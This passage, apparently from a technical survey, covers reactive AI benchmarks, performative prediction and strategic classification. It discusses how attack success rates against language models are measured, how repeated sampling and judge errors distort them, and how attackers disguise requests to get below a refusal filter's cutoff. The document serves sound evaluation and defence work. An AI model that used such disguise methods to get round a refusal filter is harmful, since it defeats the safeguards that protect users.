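Jagadeesan and colleagues turned this inequality into a search method, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe. It is a bandit method, named after slot machines, where a gambler divides plays between machines that have paid well and machines whose payouts are still unknown. After each release, the developer calculates the lowest and highest performative risk that every other model could have. The developer can discard, without releasing it, any model whose lowest possible risk exceeds another's highest. The developer then releases one of the remaining models and repeats the calculation.

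The method works without a convex risk, but it needs upper bounds on L_z and ε and access to the full data after each release. It can also be very slow. Apart from sampling error, the guaranteed average excess risk over T releases shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(d+2)), where d is at most the number of parameters and is smaller when few models come close to the best one. Halving the guaranteed excess takes 8 times as many releases if d is 1 and 4,096 times as many if d is 10.

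If the performative risk is convex, a developer can instead use a derivative-free method. They release slightly altered versions of the current model, see which alterations lower the risk, and change the model in that direction. With d parameters and an acceptable excess risk of Δ, this method needs on the order of d²/Δ² data points, or about a million for ten parameters and Δ = 0.01.

Miller and colleagues propose a plug-in method that needs less data when reactions shift the data in proportion to the parameters. The developer first releases randomly chosen models and estimates the size of the shift by linear regression. The developer then repeatedly releases a model with all parameters at zero to collect data without any reaction. With the estimated shift and these data, the developer can simulate the data for any other model and minimise the simulated risk. When the data have about as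 many dimensions as the model has parameters, the method needs on the order of d/Δ data points, or about a thousand in the same example.

In the coin example, a developer could release θ = 0 and θ = 0.2 and observe that heads comes up 70% and 74% of the time when X = +1. From these two figures, the developer can calculate the coin's bias and how strongly it reacts to the model. Minimising the resulting formula for the loss gives θ = 1/3, a model that nobody has yet released.

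In simulations with loan applicants, the plug-in method converged after a few thousand data points, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. Both found more accurate models than retraining did, even though applicants reacted only weakly to the model. When Miller and colleagues made the reaction far stronger than their theory allows, the plug-in method lost only a little accuracy, but they could not get the derivative-free method to work despite extensive tuning. The simulations were well suited to the plug-in method because the applicants' features shifted in proportion to the parameters, as that method assumes.

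The method can go wrong when the reaction has a different form. Suppose the writers of the caution benchmark ignore every model up to θ = 0.5 and react only above it. The best level stays at 1 up to that point and then falls steadily to −0.5 at θ = 1. A developer who released only the models 0 and 1 would see the same data as in the original example and choose 0.4. But the items for that model would still be at 1, and the optimal model would be 0.625. A third release between the two would reveal the mistake, but more data from the same two releases would not correct it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work by Lin and Zrnic showing that an imperfect model of the reaction can still beat a bandit search when data are scarce and the imperfection is small.

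All of these methods need many releases, so they suit a few adjustable settings better than a whole language model, as do the mixtures in the previous section. A developer could try many more settings against an automated audit. Evaluators may not welcome this, because part of the reduction in performative risk can come from steering.

### A loss that the benchmark no longer shows

A model can be both stable and optimal and still serve users badly. In the caution example with k = 1.5, the rounds settle at 0.4 if the makers keep enough old items. By then the items' best level is also 0.4, so the model's loss on the benchmark is zero. Suppose the makers built the benchmark because users needed a level of 1, and users still do. The model's loss for those users is (1 − 0.4)²/2 = 0.18. Neither retraining nor searching for the optimal model would reduce this loss, because it doesn't appear in the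 benchmark's data.

The hidden loss grows with the strength of the reaction. Permanently fixed items that represent the users' need reduce it:

| | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final model, no fixed items | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Loss shown by the benchmark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss for users | 0.056 | 0.125 | 0.18 |
| Final model, half of the items fixed | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.571 |
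| Loss shown by the benchmark | 0.02 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
| Loss for users | 0.02 | 0.056 | 0.092 |

With half of the items fixed, the final model is closer to what users need, and the benchmark shows the loss that remains. Its score looks worse than it would without the fixed items, although the model is better for users. Makers who want to leave the reactive items as they are can instead score each model separately on an anchor set drawn from the population.

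Judging the settled state requires deciding which population matters. If the real users or attackers react to models as the item writers do, the settled items represent the need correctly and the loss of 0.18 is irrelevant. If only the writers react, the benchmark has moved away from what it was meant to measure.

### Collecting the items that models get wrong

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) uses error on a fixed population as the criterion from the start. In its basic model, every item has one correct answer, and some available model gets every item right. In each round, developers find a model with an error rate of at most e on the current pool. Item writers then find that model's mistakes in the fixed population. The next pool gives equal weight to the original items and to each model's set of mistakes so far. At the end, the models answer by majority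 vote.

Three rounds reduce the error to order e². The majority vote is wrong only on items that at least two of the three models get wrong. If the original items represent the population, the first model errs on at most a share e of it. These mistakes make up half of the second pool, so the second model can repeat at most a share 2e of them, or 2e² of the population. By the same reasoning, the third model's overlaps with the first two are at most 3e² and 6e², which brings the total to at most 11e². An error level of 1% thus becomes at most 0.11%.

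More rounds may not improve on this. On some populations, the vote can still have an error rate of e²/8 after any number of rounds, because each new batch dilutes the earlier ones and later models can repeat old mistakes. A two-level design, in which each of three rounds is itself a three-round benchmark, reduces the error to order e³ but requires nine rounds of model building.

These assumptions differ from those of performative prediction. The pool has memory, the loss counts only mistakes, and there is no sensitivity bound, so two nearly identical models may lead to very different items. New items always come from the fixed population, whereas in the caution example the writers move the items away from what users need.

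The limit of e² is a worst case. In simulations by Shirali and colleagues with an image dataset and a language dataset, the error still levelled off above zero, although zero was attainable. The 20-round experiment in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* gives more favourable evidence about collecting data over many rounds. It tested models on nearly 1,000 items that experts wrote without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, training data written without a model gave the best results. By round 20, models trained on data written against an updated model made 26% fewer errors than models trained on data written without one. All the items concerned ten short passages, however, so progress may have been unusually fast.

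### Wrong answers among the hardest items

Mislabelled items make matters worse, because developers end up training largely on noise. Suppose a share δ of the population has random labels, with δ larger than e. No model can learn these labels, so the writers keep finding the items as apparent mistakes. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for on the order of δ/e rounds, such items make up at least a constant share of the pool, however small δ is.

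Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, went through a single selection of this kind. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, reports that contributors tested each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review.

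This kind of filter tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of these passed the filter, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 27%.

Reviewers did not catch all the errors. FutureHouse, a research organisation, found that published literature contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. Scale AI later did its own check of a similar subset and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

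Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole set in *HLE-Verified*. They confirmed 668 items without changes, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some repairs affected only the worked solution, which is not scored. With the repaired items, models' accuracy rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points. GPT-5.2 went from 33% to 43% overall, and from 14% to 52% on the items whose question or answer had needed repair.

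The audits do not establish how many of the errors came from selecting against models, because they did not examine the rejected questions for comparison. Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers to help find and fix faulty items. Experts made the final decisions, but the new answer keys may still favour answers that models tend to give. The 20-round experiment allows a more direct comparison because other workers relabelled every item without seeing the original label. The researchers discarded 30% of the items written without a model and 37% of those written against an updated model, mostly because the workers disagreed about the label or flagged the item as bad.

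Selecting again against a newer model would concentrate the errors further. GPT-5.2 failed 86% of the original items with a faulty question or answer, compared with 67% of all items. If a benchmark kept only the items it failed, the share of faulty items would be about 1.28 times what it was before. This effect grows as models get better at answering the sound items. To measure it, an evaluator can have experts answer a sample of items that models failed and a sample that models passed, without seeing the answer key, and compare how often the key is wrong in each sample.

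## Comparing models that faced different tests

Even with correct answer keys, a reactive benchmark can give every model a different test. Suppose that item writers study model A and write a set of items to defeat it, then do the same for model B. An evaluator scores both models on both sets and gets these error rates:

| Model scored | Items aimed at A | Items aimed at B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 40% |
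| B | 10% | 25% |

Model B makes fewer errors than model A on both tests, but a leaderboard that lists each model's result on its own test ranks A first, with a 20% error rate against B's 25%.

The own-test scores are performative risks, and the other two are cross-risks. The 5-point gap between the own-test scores reflects differences in both the models and the tests. Replacing A with B on the items aimed at A lowers the error rate by 10 points, and then switching to the items aimed at B raises it by 15. If the items are switched first, the error rate rises by 20 points, then falls by 15 when B replaces A. Averaged over the two orders, B is 12.5 points better than A, and its test is 17.5 points harder.

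This can happen without anyone favouring A. If B is the stronger model, it answers easy items correctly, so the writers keep going until they find harder ones. Scores on each model's own test therefore tend to understate the stronger model's lead and sometimes reverse the order.

Own-test scores measure only how often each model fails when people react to it in this way. They are useful if the people who react to the models in practice put in as much effort as the writers did. Even then, A's 20% could understate its failure rate in practice. The items aimed at B already exist and A fails 40% of them, so an attacker who tried them on A would succeed twice as often as the writers who studied A.

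### Scoring every model on every version

The evaluator can avoid these mistakes with a simple procedure:

1. Keep every version of the test, and score every model on every version. Five models and five versions need 25 scores instead of five, but a random sample of each version's items may be enough.
2. Score every model on an anchor set as well.
3. For each item, record which models the writers or automatic filters worked against, including the base model that each was trained from.
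4. Report the uncertainty of the differences between models, as well as of their separate scores.

The anchor set matters most when part of the table is missing. If A's developer withdrew A before the writers finished the items aimed at B, the 40% entry could not be measured. The evaluator could still compare the two models on the anchor set if A took it before being withdrawn. An anchor set stops being informative once models answer nearly every item correctly, so its items should range from easy to very hard for people.

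If the versions of the benchmark rank the models differently, the overall ranking depends on how much weight each version gets. The evaluator then has to justify the weights by the mix of cases users will meet.

Suppose each set in the table has 200 items. The 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference between the own-test scores then runs from about −3 to 13 points, so A's apparent lead could be chance. On the items aimed at A, B scores 10 points higher. The interval for this difference runs from about 6 to 14 points if B fails only items that A also fails, and from about 3 to 17 if their failures are unrelated. Models often fail on the same items, so scoring them on one set usually gives a more precise comparison than scoring each on its own set.

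These intervals account only for chance variation in which items ended up in the set. A second group of writers who studied the same model would produce a different set, and items by one writer tend to resemble each other. To measure how much this matters, an evaluator can have two or more groups write items against each model and compare the results.

Measuring rare failures takes far more items. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) covers this case and repeats earlier warnings that small evaluations give unreliable comparisons. A model that fails none of 100 items could still have a failure rate of nearly 3%, so if two models both get perfect scores, there is little evidence about which is safer.

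### Tests built against one model

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filled in a table like the one above for 18 language models. They took four existing datasets and removed the items that were easy for a chosen "adversary" model. Their filter trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the items, and drops an item if enough of the classifiers get it right. They used each of the 18 models in turn as the adversary, and scored all 18 on the remaining items.

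Filtering with a stronger adversary generally left items that were harder for all the models. On one dataset, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would have given about 33%. With all the scores within a range of about ten points, a few more or fewer correct answers could move a model several places in the ranking. The ranking changed from one adversary to the next, even when the researchers left out the model that shared the adversary's base.

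The filtering also hurt the adversary more than the other models. When a model's own base model had done the filtering, the model never rose in the ranking, and it dropped several places unless it was already too weak to fall further. The researchers had trained the scored model and the adversary separately for the task, so the two shared only a base model. A developer's next release may therefore inherit the disadvantage if it uses the same base model, and the evaluator needs to record which base model the adversary used.

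A table of cross-scores can reveal such a disadvantage. If models do especially badly on items aimed at them, their errors on their own tests add up to more than their errors on each other's tests. For A and B, the own-test errors total 45 points and the others total 50. B's test is harder for both models, but neither model does especially badly on the items aimed at it.

The evidence is thinner for items that people write. The later rounds of Adversarial NLI targeted RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model. When Phang and colleagues trained that model on ordinary data, it scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored about at chance. A score below chance makes sense because the writers had kept items on which this kind of model tends to choose a wrong answer. But only two of the 18 models had served as targets for human writers, so Phang and colleagues drew no strong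 conclusion.

The study recommends scoring a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure how hard a dataset is. Filtering with several different adversaries might spread the disadvantage more evenly among models. But it would cost more and would still favour items with disputed labels, because stronger adversaries left more items on which the original annotators had disagreed. The models in the study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so these effects may differ in size today.

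### Attack success rates

Safety tests often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates are meaningless. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities that are worth comparing and the estimates are accurate.

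In one comparison that fails the first condition, a new attack had a reported success rate of 89%, against 31% for an older one. The new attack collected 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the older attack got a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to one between two-year survival under one medical treatment and three-year survival under another.

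They also sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack, 50 times each and with very random sampling. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods, the best reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, although the judge was not identical.

A reactive test can easily give models different numbers of tries, because attackers may keep going longer against a model that is harder to break or have had more months with an older one. The evaluator can't calculate the success rate after many tries from the average rate per try. Suppose that average is 20%. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate after 49 tries is still 20%, but if each try at any request has a 20% chance of success, the rate is almost 100%. The evaluator therefore needs to log every try and compare models at the same number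 of tries.

Errors by the judge cause trouble with the second condition. Let α be the true success rate. If the judge recognises a share h of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the reported rate is on average

hα + f(1 − α).

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. But the reported rates are 60% and 46%, because h is 0.9 and f is 0.3 for one system, while h is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for the other. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) notes that public benchmarks such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT fix a single judge to make results comparable. A shared judge doesn't make them comparable if its error rates differ between systems.

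The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. In one set of results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

If experts label a sample of each system's responses, the evaluator can estimate h and f and recover the true rate as (reported rate − f)/(h − f). This gives 50% for both systems in the example. On a reactive benchmark, the evaluator should repeat the labelling for each version of the test, because new attacks can produce kinds of responses that the judge misclassifies. For example, attacks that append strings of nonsense may get confused answers that a judge mistakes for compliance.

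The requests also need checking, including those in an anchor set. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from one study. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, clearly not violate it in two, and be borderline in the other seven. A model that refused all ten would look safer than one that answered the harmless ones.

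### A benchmark simulated for 200 rounds

The closest experiment to a full reactive benchmark is a simulation. Demirel, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity*, let image and text classifiers affect the data on which they would next be tested, in imitation of benchmarks that collect more data where a model does badly. Only the share of each class changed. If Sᵢ is the current model's accuracy on class i, the share of class i in the next round is

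exp(Sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over all classes. The sign of τ gives the direction of the reaction. When τ is negative, classes that the model handles well become rarer, which is the adversarial case. When τ is positive, they become more common and the test gets easier. The reaction is stronger the closer τ is to zero.

A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are two classes and τ = −0.2. Model X is right on 95% of the first class and 71% of the second, while model Y is right on 84% and 78%. After X's release, the first class makes up only 23% of the test. After Y's release, it makes up 43%. The accuracies are:

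| Model scored | Equal shares | Mix produced by X | Mix produced by Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 83.0% | 76.6% | 81.2% |
| Y | 81.0% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

X is ahead on equal shares, but Y is ahead when each model faces its own mix. The full table showed a single winner for A and B, but it doesn't here, because X beats Y on the mix that Y produces and loses to Y on the mix that X produces. X is the better choice whenever the first class makes up more than 39% of the cases that users encounter.

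Demirel and colleagues observed such a reversal on CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They trained several models from different random starting points and compared their accuracy on balanced data, their accuracy after deployment, and a forecast of the latter:

| | Balanced data | After deployment | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 82.60% | 72.50% | 76.42% |
| Model 2 | 82.12% | 78.72% | 77.66% |
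| Model 3 | 81.80% | 75.90% | 77.53% |

Model 1 went from first to last. The forecast got the new order right, though a random ordering of three models would be right one time in six. It was almost 4 points too high for Model 1 and put Models 2 and 3 nearly level when they were 2.8 points apart. The accuracies after deployment are own-test scores, and the comparison has no cross-scores, so it doesn't show which model would do best on a common mix of classes other than the balanced one.

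The forecasts came from an "adapter", a small neural network that learns how the class shares in the next round depend on a model's accuracy on each class. It trains on the accuracies and shares of earlier rounds. The system can then use the predicted shares to correct the classifier's predictions in advance. It multiplies the probability of each class by its predicted share, divides by its share in the original training data, and picks the class with the highest result. If the adapter predicts that a class will be twice as common as in training, that class's probability doubles before the comparison. This is the best possible correction if the probabilities and predicted shares are accurate and the items within each class stay the same.

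In the main experiments, Demirel and colleagues chose values of τ that initially cut accuracy by 2, 5 or 10 percentage points and then simulated 200 rounds. Under the strongest reaction, the adapter raised average accuracy over an unchanged classifier by 3.31 points on CIFAR100 and 4.25 on ImageNet100, another image dataset. On two text datasets, the gains were 2.83 and 1.3 points. A correction based on the true future shares would have gained 9.4 points on CIFAR100 and 6.88 on ImageNet100. The adapter typically adjusted within the first ten updates.

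When the benchmark reacted most strongly, retraining the classifier on each round's data did worse than not retraining it. The retrained classifier favored the classes that had just been common, and the benchmark then made those classes rarer. The adapter kept helping when the researchers replaced the classifier with larger ones, because it had learned how the benchmark reacts rather than how one classifier behaves. An evaluator could try the same with a real benchmark by learning how accuracy in each category affects the next round's items.

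A real benchmark's reaction to models would be harder to learn than the simulated one. In the simulation, one fixed formula governed the reaction, and the designers gave the adapter the right quantity as input. In a harder test, they also restricted each round to images from two randomly chosen domains. Average accuracy was 78.25% with the adapter and 75.39% without it, but both figures had standard errors above 3 points.

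*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) shows that an evaluator can use data from before a model's release to calculate its error rate afterward, if the form and strength of the reaction are known. Suppose an app labels 40% of roads as busy and the rest as quiet, and 90% of the labels in each group are correct. Its error rate is 10%. Drivers then respond to the labels, so that a "busy" label halves the probability that a road is busy, from 90% to 45%, while a "quiet" label raises it from 10% to 28%. The app is now wrong about 55% of the roads it labels busy and 28% of those it labels quiet, or 38.8% overall. The paper extends the method to reactions that are only approximately known, but someone still has to supply the approximation.

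### Telling reaction from outside drift

Cross-scores can show that one version of a test is harder than another, but not why. To find out, the evaluator can use the design from earlier sections, in which some writers see the new model and others don't. Suppose an older reference model fails 20% of last round's items. In the new round, it fails 26% of the items by writers who never saw the new model and 35% of those by writers who did. Outside drift then accounts for 6 points of the increase, and the writers' reaction to the new model accounts for the other 9.

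Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out how many cases such a comparison needs. Their own method tests whether predictions change outcomes, by giving each case a random prediction and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. With a standard chi-squared test at the 5% level, the minimum number of cases per group is

N = 3.841 × (2s − s²) / (2d²),

where s is the sum of the two groups' rates and d is the difference between them. For rates of 26% and 35%, N is about 200. At that size the test would detect the effect only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many cases. For rates of 26% and 27%, N rises to about 15,000. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with the available number of cases.

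The formula treats the cases as independent, so a benchmark with only a few writers needs more items than the formula gives. The simple test also assumes that the effect is the same for every kind of case. If seeing the new model leads writers to make mathematics items harder and history items easier, the two changes could cancel out and the test would detect no effect.

Gower-Winter and colleagues' CheckerBoard detector accounts for lasting differences between groups by swapping their treatments after each period. An evaluator could show the new model to writers on half of the topics, then switch the halves in the next round. In simulations, the detector was robust to sudden outside changes unless they came more often than the swaps. A gradual change could still cause errors, for example if a cluster of cases drifted from one block to another within a period.

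The detector found nothing in a credit card dataset in which the rarer class made up only 0.17% of cases, so it may also miss reactions that involve rare failures. Once a deployed model and its data had settled into a stable state, there was no more drift to detect, so an evaluator should test for a reaction early.

Standard drift detectors can't identify the cause of a change, and they may also miss the change itself. In the same simulations, a common detector that tracks the data's distribution detected most of the drift that a deployed model caused. Another, which raises an alarm when errors increase, detected none of it because the reaction didn't increase the model's errors. A benchmark owner who looks only for falling scores would likewise miss a reaction that makes the test easier. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* recommends combining several measures, because changes in the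 inputs and changes in the correct answers show up in different measures, while accuracy combines the effects of both.

If the benchmark reacts, its confidence intervals also need to change. In the caution example, sampling errors carry over from one round to the next, but an ordinary 95% interval accounts only for the error from the latest round. After many rounds, it would contain the stable value about 91% of the time for k = 0.5, but only about 61% for k = 0.9.

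*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives confidence intervals that account for the inherited errors, both for the model in a given round and for the stable model. Calculating them requires knowing how the data respond to small changes in the model, which the developer can estimate by releasing slightly altered versions. In experiments that included a system for routing requests between language models, ordinary intervals often missed the stable model, though they covered their usual target, the best model for the current data, about as often as they should.

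These intervals require the convexity and smoothness conditions of the convergence theorem and large samples in every round. The data must also depend only on the current model, which excludes pools that keep old items. They must change smoothly with that model, which excludes suites replaced at a threshold, and no release may make new kinds of items possible. Zhang and colleagues provide similar intervals for several developers at once. They also cover performatively optimal models, but then the developer must specify a formula for how the data react to the model, and the method tolerates only mild errors in that formula.

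Another approach uses conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask when this guarantee can hold on the data that a stable model produces. They measure how strongly the data react to the model by L, which bounds how much the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the model. If a developer calibrates the sets on fresh data from a model at distance r from the stable one, the guarantee weakens by at most Lr. With L = 0.5 and r = 0.1, a 90% guarantee becomes 85%.

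The amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so it is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, any method that guarantees the chosen coverage for every possible reaction must sometimes give sets that contain every answer, which are useless to the user. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove this for the worst case, so a particular benchmark with a strong reaction may still be manageable.

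None of these three inference methods allows for outside drift. Lee and Zrnic allow for it, but they take its share of the data as given and analyse how well retraining keeps up with it. To use any of these intervals on a changing benchmark, an evaluator first has to estimate the drift separately, for example from the writers who never saw the new model.

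## Tests with attackers who adapt

Attackers react to a model because they want it to do something it would otherwise refuse. An evaluator who can describe what attackers want, and how much effort it takes them to change an attack, can calculate the distribution map instead of estimating it from past rounds. Strategic classification, the special case of performative prediction in which people change their inputs to get a better decision, allows this calculation. Brückner and Scheffer proposed an early version in 2011 with spam filters in mind, according to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020). *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" then changes the inputs.

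Most of this literature assumes that each person chooses a best response:

x_BR = the x′ that maximises u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x).

Here u(x′, θ) is what the person gains when the model θ judges the input x′, and c(x′, x) is the cost of changing x into x′. To draw a data point from D(θ), Perdomo and colleagues take a case (x, y) from the original population, replace x with x_BR and keep the outcome y the same. For example, someone who opens extra credit cards to improve a credit score is no more likely to repay a loan. Because only the inputs change, their relationship to the outcomes changes too.

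People who adapt to a model sometimes change the outcome it predicts. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, distinguishes gaming from genuine improvement, such as a student studying more to get into a school. Similarly, an attacker who rewrites a request until the model answers may have made the request harmless, so the evaluator has to check whether the final version is still harmful.

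For a simple case, suppose that a bank predicts the risk of default with a linear score, θ·x. Applicants want a low score, so their utility is −θ·x′. Let the cost be ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε), which means that a change twice as large costs four times as much. Each applicant maximises

−θ·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε).

The gradient with respect to x′ is −θ − (x′ − x)/ε. Setting it to zero gives

x′ = x − εθ.

With a single feature, θ = 2 and ε = 0.5, every applicant lowers the feature by 1. This lowers the score by 2 at a cost of 1, and any further change would add more to the cost than it took off the score. If the bank used the model φ instead, the same applicant would move to x − εφ, which is ε‖θ − φ‖ away from x − εθ. The ε in the cost function is therefore also the sensitivity of the distribution map, so the data are more sensitive to the model when inputs are easier to change.

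In this example, every applicant's score falls by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same and the bank could correct for the shift by moving its cutoff. That correction no longer works when only some people adapt. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), only the bad cases adapt, and they can come to look like the good ones. This is closer to an attack test, because ordinary users have little reason to disguise their requests.

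### Moving first

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other responds after seeing it. Here the defender leads by releasing the model θ, and the population follows by producing the data D(θ). The defender's loss is Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is the performative risk. The defender's best choice, the Stackelberg equilibrium, minimises this loss and is therefore the performatively optimal model.

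A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium between the defender and the population, in which each side's choice is best given the other's. (The Nash equilibrium in an earlier section was among developers who all anticipated the population's reaction.) If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a stable model, and Perdomo and colleagues show that its performative risk exceeds the leader's minimum by at most

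2L_z·ε(L_θ + L_z·ε)/γ,

where L_θ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the model. This is the earlier bound on the distance between the two models, multiplied by the fastest rate at which performative risk can change.

When attackers react strongly, the leader's best choice may not be stable. Suppose a filter gives each request a suspicion score and refuses any request at or above a cutoff. Ordinary requests are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. Attackers' requests start at 1, but disguising them can lower the score by up to 0.5. The loss is the share of ordinary requests that the filter refuses plus the share of attacks that get through. A defender who moves first should choose a cutoff of 0.5, which refuses a sixth of ordinary requests but which no attacker can get below.

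Retraining would undo this choice. Attackers who cannot get through have no reason to disguise their requests, so the new data contain attacks only at 1. On these data, a cutoff of 0.8 looks perfect, because it stops every attack and refuses no ordinary requests. Once the defender adopts it, attackers move to just below 0.8. Further retraining lowers the cutoff step by step to 0.5, the attackers give up, and the cycle starts again. A developer who judges a safeguard by recent traffic may remove it because the disguised attacks it deters do not appear in that traffic.

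A defender can also do well against recorded attacks and still choose badly as a leader. Ordinary regret, which an earlier section used to find stable mixtures, compares the defender's loss with that of the best fixed model on the same recorded data. Stackelberg regret compares it with the loss the best fixed model would have had on the data its own release would have produced. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, proved that in the worst case the two kinds of average regret cannot both approach zero.

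The Stackelberg equilibrium may not be best for society, even if a defender can find it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that this equilibrium is best for the institution but imposes a high burden on individuals. In the filter example, a sixth of ordinary requests would need rephrasing, and the defender's loss does not include that effort.

Finding the equilibrium can be hard too. *Strategic Classification* proves that even approximating the leader's best result is NP-hard for general cost functions, so there is probably no efficient method. It gives a nearly optimal method for a narrower class of cost functions, but *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* calls it unrealistic that, under this class, people can always change at least one of any two inputs into the other at zero cost.

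*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) proves that an equilibrium still exists when attackers weigh gains and losses more like real people than like perfectly rational agents. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the loss is continuous and that the classifier's score changes continuously with the input and the model.

### Simulated loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues used the rule x − εθ in the credit simulation mentioned earlier. They took 18,357 records from a Kaggle dataset, and 45% of the people in those records had defaulted on a loan. Each record had ten features, of which applicants could change three: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real estate loans they had. The bank used logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. Applicants changed their features in response to each new classifier, but their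 recorded default outcomes stayed the same.

The researchers tried ε = 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining settled when ε was at the low end of this range and diverged when it was 1,000. The theorem guarantees convergence only when ε is below γ/β, which was at most 0.027 here because γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2. In a smaller version with two features, retraining settled close to the performatively optimal classifier at ε = 25 but kept oscillating at ε = 100.

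The largest values of ε imply implausibly strong reactions. Perdomo and colleagues scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, so with ε = 1,000, a parameter of only 0.01 would make every applicant change a feature by ten standard deviations. The simulation therefore gives mild support for retraining when reactions are moderate. But it assumes that applicants know the classifier and respond to it exactly, and it computes their responses from a formula rather than using observed behaviour.

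In the code of WhyNot, a software package that includes the simulator, simulated applicants also return to their original features before each response. Another setting lets them continue from their current features. Under an unchanged classifier, they would then move by another εθ every round without limit, because the penalty applies only to the new change. Attackers are more like applicants in the second setting, since they can keep using what they have learned.

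### Slow and fast defenders

So far, the population has always finished responding before the defender released another model. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of moves depends on which side adapts faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the emails that get past it most often, so the defender leads, as in the usual theory. But if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, an email that beats the current filter soon stops working. Spammers do better to choose emails that will still get through after the filter has adapted, so they lead.

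Zrnic and colleagues prove that if one side adapts much faster than the other and both learn sensibly, they approach the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads. They also find cases in which both sides do better when the defender adapts faster.

One of their examples simplifies as follows. The outcome equals a feature x, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. People can raise x by any amount q up to 2 without changing the outcome. The defender predicts θx, with no constant term that could cancel the inflation. The average loss is

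½[(1 − θ)² + q²θ²],

and people gain qθ, the amount by which they raise the prediction.

| | Inflation q | Weight θ | Defender's loss | People's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow defender leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fast defender follows | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

People facing a slow defender inflate the feature as much as they can, so the defender gives it little weight from the start. A fast defender responds to any q with θ = 1/(1 + q²). People then gain q/(1 + q²), which is largest at q = 1. They hold back because more inflation would make the defender give the feature less weight. If they could raise x by at most 1, the order of moves would make no difference. In the logistic regression model that Zrnic and colleagues analysed, neither side was ever worse off with a fast defender, and simulations showed the same result.

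Many attack tests are closer to a zero-sum game, where the defender loses whatever the attackers gain. In such a game, following is never worse than leading. In the filter example, a fast defender can leave the cutoff above 0.6 until a disguised attack appears, then lower it only as far as that attack requires. At worst, the cutoff ends up at 0.5, which a slow defender would have needed from the start.

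This comparison leaves out the attacks that succeed before the defender catches up. A slow defender needs many releases to learn how attackers respond. Zrnic and colleagues prove a bound on the average excess risk that shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) over T releases, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many releases. If both sides prefer to lead, each may also slow down to wait for the other.

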